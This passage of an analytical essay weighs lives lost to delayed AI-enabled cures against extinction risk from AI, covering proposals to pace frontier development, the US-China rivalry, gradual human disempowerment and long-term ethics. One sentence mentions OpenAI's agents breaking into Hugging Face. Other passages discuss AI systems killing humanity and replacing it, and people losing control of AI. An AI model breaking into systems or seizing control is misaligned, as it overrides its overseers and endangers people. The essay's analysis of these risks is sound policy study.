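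Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. In his view, a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, but today's models are worth studying. His proposal is close to Bostrom's idea of a short pause near the end, except that companies would go on training models. They would take enough time to make the models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

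On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into an outline for a law. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states mustn't build it first and that its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. His law would require companies to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it, and evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk or whose abilities had outgrown its safeguards.

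The most novel part is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable model to improve its successors. This is well designed for patients because it restricts only that use. A cancer laboratory could work with the new model from the first day, if the model was safe to release. The waiting period would, however, delay whatever the next model would have discovered.

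Anthropic has also voluntarily delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January to improve security and alignment. It will try a 14-day version of the waiting period, during which it will still use new models for safety research. Smaller research projects continue in the meantime, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

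Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He welcomes much of the plan but thinks it would gain far too little time. Based on his group's model, he estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, imposed in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if maintained throughout, would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Postponing one training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. All these estimates are medians with wide ranges.

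The earlier estimate of 15.5 million deaths for each year that cures are delayed gives a rough idea of how many people might die because of these delays. The figures in the table use the white-collar milestone for the two waiting periods and the assumption that cures are delayed by as long as AI is. The last column shows how much the risk of everyone dying would have to fall to save the same number of people alive today.

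| Measure | Delay | Deaths from later cures | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postponing one training run | 2 to 3 days | 85,000 to 130,000 | 0.001 to 0.002 points |
| 14-day wait | about 4 weeks | 1.2 million | 0.015 points |
| 60-to-90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months | 4.5 to 6.5 million | 0.06 to 0.08 points |
| Amodei's extra time | 1 to 2 years | 15.5 to 31 million | 0.19 to 0.38 points |
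| A ten-year slowdown | 10 years | 155 million | 1.9 points |

Lifland says getting the risk very low would take many years. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. He wants governments to use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have companies resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. He would also rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research than let them advance whenever their safeguards look adequate.

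The argument between Amodei and Lifland is mostly about how quickly safety research works. Suppose the risk that everyone dies is still 15% after two years of pacing, and that eight more years would bring it down to 2%. Delaying cures by those eight years would lead to about 124 million deaths, or 1.5% of the population, but it would cut the risk by 13 points. The longer wait would be well worth it, even for someone who cares only about people alive today. If two years had already brought the risk down to 2%, waiting another eight would be a serious mistake.

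Bostrom's assumptions make the first case much closer, because in his model a successful launch gives people 1,400 years of life. With his yearly death rate of 2.5%, launching at a 15% risk of failure gives people about 1,190 expected years, and waiting another eight years gives them about 1,130. With a more realistic death rate of 1%, waiting gives them about 1,270. So Lifland's position holds up fairly well even in a model that favours speed, provided the extra years make AI safer.

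### The lead over China

Amodei would like his plan to gain a year or two, which is longer than the lead American companies usually have over Chinese ones. He says that lead is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Slowing down instead of stopping doesn't get around this. Let $L$ be the American lead and $r$ the fraction of normal speed at which American companies go on working, while Chinese companies carry on at the usual pace. China catches up after

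$$t = \frac{L}{1-r},$$

by which time American AI is $(1-r)\,t = L$ behind where it would have been. With a nine-month lead, half speed lasts 18 months and a quarter speed lasts 12, but both buy nine months of delay. The United States can spend its lead quickly or slowly, but it can't delay AI by more than the lead without losing it.

One way to get more time is to slow China down. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off China's remote access to data centres. He also wants tougher measures against distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a better one. If Chinese companies rely heavily on learning from American models, they would slow down whenever the Americans did, and the formula would be too pessimistic.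 The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei underestimates the American lead, especially if China had to advance the frontier itself.

The other way is an agreement. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, wants the two countries to negotiate a freeze on new models until both can be sure that people will stay in control, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. President Trump wrote that China is the only one happy about fears of AI going rogue. But the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, according to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That reaction suggests that export controls, which might gain time if there is no agreement, could make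 an agreement harder to reach.

Many people treat the rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the payoffs as supporters of a race see them. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both do.

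Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because a race also endangers the winner, which could lose control of its AI or provoke a war. Suppose this lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5. Racing is then still the best response to a rival who races, but a country that expects the other to hold back does better by holding back too. Each country most needs assurance that the other will hold back, so inspections are much more valuable than a head start. Amodei partly agrees, but says any agreement must be either impossible to cheat on or so limited that cheating wouldn't be militarily fatal.

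Lifland's immediate pause would have to produce such an agreement quickly, because if the American lead is nine months, a complete stop would use it up in nine months. The two governments have so far taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is far easier to agree on than inspections of each other's data centres.

### Competitors and patients

Smaller AI companies suspect that pacing AI development would benefit the companies asking for it. David Bellamy, who works on open AI models at the Institute of Foundation Models, told NPR that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. If the whole industry froze, whoever had the best model that day would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, said a slowdown that companies arranged privately would protect the few laboratories with the most computing power and money. In *Who Should Pace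 the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's worry may be genuine but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when he proposed slowing down.

This objection is strong against a freeze that covers everyone but weak against a rule that covers only the leaders. Mynavi News reports that Amodei's proposed law would apply to companies at or near the frontier. If those companies had to wait 90 days between steps and Bellamy's institute didn't, the institute would close part of the gap. But once a smaller company caught up, it would have to pay for the same audits and evaluators with a fraction of the revenue.

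In September, four people who pay for AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models. They accuse the companies of making an illegal deal to slow development, which they say will delay improvements to their subscriptions. Antitrust law rightly treats agreements between rivals to hold back a product as suspect. Amodei had already acknowledged that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need the government's support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that companies needn't wait for an antitrust exemption to start work on safety, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The suit mainly threatens agreements between companies to slow down, since a company that slows down alone makes no deal and a law passed by Congress isn't a private agreement.

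OpenAI's latest proposal is in that middle ground. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they couldn't understand it. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. They also said it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, partly for medicine, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

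OpenAI suggests setting the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the figure is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, what would happen to a company that ignored it, or who would check compliance, a task Amodei would leave to the law.

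Outsiders can't currently tell whether a company has slowed down, so someone has to check. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic had also told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, before presenting it to the public as a safety measure. The blog still believes there was some delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem, but Mowshowitz says the companies haven't given them access to everything an employee would see.

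A slowdown is less far-fetched than it seemed in June. That month, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said there was "zero chance" of one and that Elon Musk would never slow down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that by September Musk had said he supported the idea, and OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what OpenAI calls a "real competitive cost". Musk's support committed him to little, but OpenAI's pause shows that a leading company can stop when it is worried enough.

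The critics in NPR's report talk about market share, subscriptions and China, but don't mention patients. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose a race, state the medical argument that if aligned AI would cure diseases and slow ageing, it is better to have it sooner, all else being equal. This argument is strongest against a long slowdown. A delay of a few months might not hold up cures, because treatments already queue for trials, but over ten years researchers would run out of ideas that today's models could help them find.

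Safety work can also bring medical benefits sooner. Better safeguards against bioweapons might have spared cancer researchers the temporary block on biology questions in Anthropic's Fable 5. A month spent on such work may delay cures by less than a month, or not at all.

Amodei's reasons for not stopping make it hard to tell how much weight he gives to cures. In June, Anthropic supported a pause on condition that several leading laboratories in several countries stopped together, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei now calls stopping undesirable as well as infeasible. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would accept an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. If China joined, Amodei would have only two objections left, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. If he still refused, it would be largely for the sake of people waiting for cures, and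 he would owe everyone else a much fuller explanation of why he thinks the risk is small enough.

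## Who steers technological development in the long run

Amodei's argument concerns patients who are alive today. But if humanity survives for even a few thousand more years, most of the people affected by today's decisions about AI haven't been born yet. Counting them can make one option clearly better when the choice would otherwise be close. Over such long periods, it also matters whether people still choose the direction of technology.

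### What a delay costs over a billion years

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the best-known essay on this, came out more than twenty years before his paper on timing. It opens with an apparent argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy, has about 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, humanity loses more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling the region. If computers could run human minds, the figure would be about $10^{29}$.

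Bostrom nevertheless concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny part of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. He estimates that a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible no matter who enjoys it, should accept a delay of over 10 million years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

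A simple formula gives the same answer. Suppose the future would last $T$ years, all equally good. A delay of $d$ years loses a share $d/T$ of it, and lowering the risk by $\Delta$ saves roughly a share $\Delta$. The two balance when

$$d = \Delta\,T.$$

The table shows how long a delay is worth accepting to reduce risk by one percentage point. The first row uses the middle estimate of 15.5 million deaths for each year cures are delayed.

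| Who or what counts | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|
| Only people alive today | about 5 years |
| A future of 10,000 years | 100 years |
| A future of a billion years | 10 million years |
| A billion years, each counting 3% less than the one before | about 4 months |

The argument doesn't depend on humans settling other galaxies, because even 10,000 more years of ordinary human history would justify a far longer delay than the interests of people now alive would. But it depends heavily on valuing distant well-being as much as well-being now. Bostrom says that his conclusion holds under some discounting, and that utilitarians usually reject discounting. In this simple model, though, someone who discounts future well-being at 3% a year has no reason on these grounds to accept even a one-year delay.

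Bostrom's essay also contains an early version of the argument in his later paper. He wrote that someone who holds the person-affecting view should care about speed as well as safety, because some people now alive might live to enjoy an extraordinary future if technology arrived quickly.

### When progress brings the end closer

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, finds a gap in the general case for speeding up progress. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he pictures history as a curve showing the quality of life over time. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he treats the value of the future as the area under this curve. If everything from science to moral norms moved a year ahead, the curve would shift a year to the left. Whether that is good depends on what eventually ends the curve.

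Suppose, using invented numbers, that quality of life is 1 today, rises steadily to 2 over a century, and then drops to zero because humanity dies out. Total quality of life over the century is 150. If an asteroid causes the extinction, its date is fixed, so advancing progress by a year replaces a year at about 1 with a year at about 2, and the total rises to 151. If humanity dies out because of something it invents at the end of the century, advancing progress by a year also brings extinction a year sooner. This removes a year at about 1, and the total falls to 149. Ord compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better.

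He doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing against progress. His two cases do imply a break-even point, however. Let $p$ be the probability that progress itself determines when humanity ends, and let $q_{now}$ and $q_{end}$ be the quality of life at the start and the end. Moving everything ahead by a year is worthwhile if

$$p < 1 - \frac{q_{now}}{q_{end}}.$$

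General acceleration is worthwhile if the chance that humanity destroys itself is below 50%, assuming life becomes twice as good, or below 90%, assuming it becomes ten times as good. People who expect life to become much better can therefore favour general acceleration even if they think humanity will probably destroy itself.

Speeding up medicine wouldn't speed up everything, and a cure for Alzheimer's doesn't bring extinction any closer. Ord is open to speeding up some kinds of progress and not others. But he points out that if speeding up everything would be harmful and speeding up medicine would be good, then speeding up everything except medicine must be even more harmful than speeding up everything. AI companies are using the same general-purpose models to speed up both medicine and other fields.

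*Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* cites a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who argue that faster growth can lower total existential risk because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage and because richer societies will give up more for safety. If a stage carries a 0.1% risk of extinction every year, getting through it in 50 years instead of 100 cuts the total risk from 9.5% to 4.9%.

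Moving faster reduces the total risk when the danger comes from time passing, as it does with nuclear weapons on alert. Launching a superintelligence looks more like a risk that comes with the invention itself, which speed doesn't reduce. Ten inventions that each carry an independent 1% risk have a combined risk of about 9.6%, whether people develop them over a decade or a century, and haste might raise the risk of each one.

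### Whether replacement by AI would waste the future

Another critic, an advocate of faster AI in online debates, accepts Bostrom's enormous estimates of the future's value but denies that AI threatens it. The critic argues that an asteroid could wipe out intelligent life on Earth for good, whereas AI systems that killed all humans would still exist, and might build a civilisation of their own and settle the galaxy. For a utilitarian who counts the well-being of every sentient being, the loss would be 8 billion lives instead of a billion years of value. The critic concludes that people who want to delay AI for the sake of the far future are really acting out of loyalty to their own species, which isn't a utilitarian reason.

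He agrees that it would be a disaster if everyone alive died, but he thinks we should weigh that against the deaths caused by delaying cures. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. The earlier break-even estimates support both judgements for people alive today.

The critic adds that every generation dies and leaves the world to others, and he isn't sure that AI successors would be much worse than human ones. Opponents often reply that machines may feel nothing, in which case their civilisation would contain no well-being. Others say that human parents pass on much of what they value through genes and culture, and that AI systems would share far less of it. He answers that AI systems learn from human writing and training, and that nobody has good evidence about what they will want. An AI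 civilisation might be worth much less than ours or much more.

That symmetry is less convincing for the AI systems he has in mind. An AI that has killed 8 billion people to get its way has already shown how little weight it gives to the well-being of others, so we should expect its civilisation to be worse than one built by an average AI. It is also hard to make the replacement argument strong enough. Let $v$ be the value of the AI civilisation compared with the human one. The longest worthwhile delay becomes

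$$d = \Delta\,(1-v)\,T.$$

If there is a one in ten chance that the machines feel nothing, and otherwise their civilisation is as good as ours, $v$ is 0.9. Avoiding one percentage point of risk then justifies a million years of delay instead of 10 million. The critic can call a short delay pointless only if AI successors are worth, on average, almost exactly as much as humans, or more.

One argument against delaying AI for the sake of the distant future is that nobody can predict effects over such long periods. Experts disagree even about what a housing policy will do in twenty years. Anyone who justifies a delay by its effect on the next billion years has to show that it would change the future permanently, rather than just postpone a transition to AI rule that would happen anyway. This is a serious problem for a pause that only adds time. If the same risk returns each decade, surviving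 this one gains only about a decade of human history. The long-term case for waiting is much stronger when people use the time to achieve something lasting, such as a proven method of aligning AI or an institution that can stop a dangerous project.

### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose the ability to steer technological development even if no AI rebelled. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they can't function without them. About 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labour, so ordinary people have money and businesses make what those people want. Governments rely on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Votes and boycotts help too, but this dependence on people may matter more, and it is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

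If AI does the work, companies and governments depend less on people, even if nobody planned it. A company that keeps people in every decision may lose customers to a faster rival, and a country may automate its administration because its neighbours have. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less reason to educate people or keep them healthy. It could share out the profits as a basic income, but citizens would then rely on a state that no longer needs their work or taxes.

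Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute from relative disempowerment. In the absolute form, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities. In the relative form, people may stay rich and healthy but have little influence over what happens. Relative disempowerment complicates this dispute more, because the cures would arrive and patients would have no reason to object to any particular step.

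*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for patterns of disempowerment in how people use language models, suggests how people might start to lose control. They will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with fully autonomous AI. If those teams win even though their work no longer reflects their human members' values, important decisions could drift away from what people want while people still appear to be making them.

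This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has shown the effect in a whole society. The best evidence comes from "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and tend to answer less to their citizens. Norway is an exception, as it was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. Pensioners are another encouraging case, since democratic governments spend heavily on them even though most do little paid work. However, the workers who pay for pensions expect to retire one day, and a society of AI workers would not have that reason to be generous.

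*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, answers that people will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue, but they worry that politicians will ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, until voting makes little difference.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a different criticism, that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In real societies, people notice what is happening to them and organise against it. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrives. The public calls to slow down in 2026 fit this picture better than one in which people gradually lose control without resisting. But a society can fight over AI and still end up with people in a weaker position.

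Any of this would become a catastrophe if it led to lock-in, where an early choice about values or power becomes very hard to reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Medicine could contribute to lock-in. If millions of people came to depend on treatments that only AI systems could design, make and adjust, a government might keep the legal right to switch those systems off but be unable to do so without killing patients.

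It may be possible to spot the problem early. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems. Anthropic's figure for the research that Claude "leads" is an early measure of this sort, though it is self-reported and covers only one company.

### A century of decisions in ten years

Even people who keep all their formal power may not have time to use it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. They reason that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once the two are similar in size, overall research should speed up enormously.

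"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes a thought experiment in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen ten times faster. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within a day would probably have been quite different and much riskier. At the same pace, one American presidential term would contain as much technological change as the 40 years from 1985 to 2025.

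The thought experiment doesn't show that people would decide badly, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers might help them decide faster. The forecast extends trends in computing power and algorithms from early 2025, but the speed-up measured so far is much smaller than forecast. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about a twofold speed-up, and it covered only AI development.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up fields that depend on reasoning and simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, more than fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development. New weapons and surveillance methods could therefore arrive well before most cures. People who accept faster development for the sake of medicine might have to live through the most dangerous years first.

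Slow institutions hurt patients too. In 2020 the FDA held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If the world moved ten times as fast, a month's wait would be like ten months today. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to prepare before any such acceleration, because some decisions will come up before trustworthy superintelligence exists to help.

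### Whether anyone steers now

These worries assume that people control technology today. *The future of AI is already written* (2025), by Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, disputes this. It compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley rather than a captain choosing a course. Mechanize argues that physics and economic incentives have largely determined which technologies people will develop and in what order, so bans can only delay them.

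If technological determinism were true, it would undermine the long-term argument for delay, because no pause could put humanity on a better path. People would still die waiting for later cures, so a determinist has a good reason to hurry. Mechanize also has a commercial reason to believe in determinism. Luke Drago, who runs a different AI company, complains in *Technocalvinism* that this view amounts to telling people they can't win and might as well join in. He thinks societies can choose to develop some technologies before others.

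The best evidence against Mechanize's view is that people have held back valuable technologies. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists nuclear energy, geoengineering, human cloning and genetically edited babies. The last two are striking because they could be useful to a country that developed them, yet almost no country has tried, even without a formal agreement. Grace also points out that economic pressure is often weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, when hundreds of thousands of Americans were dying of bacterial illness every year.

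A determinist can answer that most of these are delays. That is partly fair, and a claim of inevitability is very hard to refute, since its supporters can always say "not yet". But the dispute about cures is also about delays, and a delay of a few decades determines whether someone now aged 60 gets a treatment. It also matters a great deal whether people learn to control a powerful AI before or after they build it.

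One of Grace's examples should trouble both sides because it best shows that people can hold back a medical technology, but also shows how many may die when they do. From the 1970s to the 2000s, the FDA banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. At that rate, 15 million people died in thirty years, roughly the middle estimate of deaths from a one-year delay to all AI-enabled cures. A vaccine would have taken time to start saving lives, and would have saved only some of these people.

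Jan Kulveit, who was lead author on *Gradual Disempowerment* and has also replied to Mechanize online, grants that humanity isn't a very coordinated agent at present. He thinks it is becoming more of one, and that a civilisation able to form intentions could choose among possible technologies. That is a hope about the future, and it leaves open who would form the intentions.

### Which humans

A few people currently have most of the "human control" over technology, though the term sounds as if everyone shares it. *Human agency at stake*, a response to the debate over Mechanize, observes that if some people's actions have much larger effects than others', a small number of individuals may set the course of history. A dozen executives and officials could steer AI without the public having any say, in which case the self-government argument for human-led research would do little to justify their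 control.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, doubt that even those executives are in control. Each company can slow itself but not its rivals, and the same is true of countries. Investors have funded rapid development. The Information, a technology publication, estimates that Anthropic alone signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that organisations give control away through successive delegations, rather than AI taking it, until nobody is in a position to refuse.

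They define control as the ability of particular people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time, with consequences for those people if they fail to act. They want every company, investor, regulator and user of advanced AI to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
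- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An adequate answer gives a name, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a way to stop that the organisation has used or tested. If the organisation has never stopped anything, it should say so. A single company could provide this within a week without slowing down. The answer would help outsiders tell whether control is real or exists only in a policy document. It wouldn't give the public any power, though, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues regard contracts and laws as later steps.

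Their questions are also one-sided, covering who is responsible for allowing a dangerous system but not who is responsible for stopping a useful one. The people who oversee AI could develop the same bias towards delay as drug regulators. Records of decisions about medical AI could include who rejected a system and an estimate of what patients lost as a result.

Surveys suggest that the American public wants AI to be developed more slowly than companies have been developing it. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% prioritised developing AI as quickly as possible. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution, reported later that year that 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI shouldn't be developed until it is proven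 safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development.

The wording matters a lot in both surveys. The 64% combines people who would wait for proof with people who would never go ahead, and many supporters of an early launch also say they want the system to be safe. The Gallup question sets speed against safety and doesn't mention medicine. People might answer differently if the slower option meant a cancer treatment would arrive five years later. Both surveys also came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and they included only Americans, who are about 4% of the people a superintelligence could affect. They are good evidence that few Americans want speed regardless of the risk, but they can't show how much delay people would accept for safety.

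### Deciding slowly once it is safe

Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, and MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would first reduce the risk of catastrophe to a low level, then take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future is worth having. Until then, people would avoid irreversible steps, such as handing power to AI permanently or settling other galaxies under one set of values.

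If the long-term future counts fully, a thousand years of reflection would be worthwhile even if it made the future only slightly better, because it would take up just a millionth of a billion-year future. For people alive now, the harm depends on what is delayed. If medicine were delayed too, a 50-year reflection would lead to about 775 million deaths on the middle estimate, and most people now over 40 wouldn't live to see the end of it.

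But most of medicine needn't wait. A drug for lung disease doesn't commit anyone to a particular future, and a regulator can withdraw it. Ending ageing is a harder case because it could contribute to lock-in. Old rulers and old ideas now lose their hold partly because people die, and a dictator who never aged might never leave power. But people who had stopped ageing could take part in a long reflection without giving up the rest of their lives, which is a reason to look for such treatments first, if people can find them without a launch they might not survive.

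Critics of the idea say material and moral progress go together, since free societies need wealth to defend themselves and people often learn what they value by living with new inventions. Someone would also have to enforce the rule against irreversible steps. An authority strong enough to stop every company and government on Earth for centuries would have more power than any in history. If it kept that power after the reflection ended, it would cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent.
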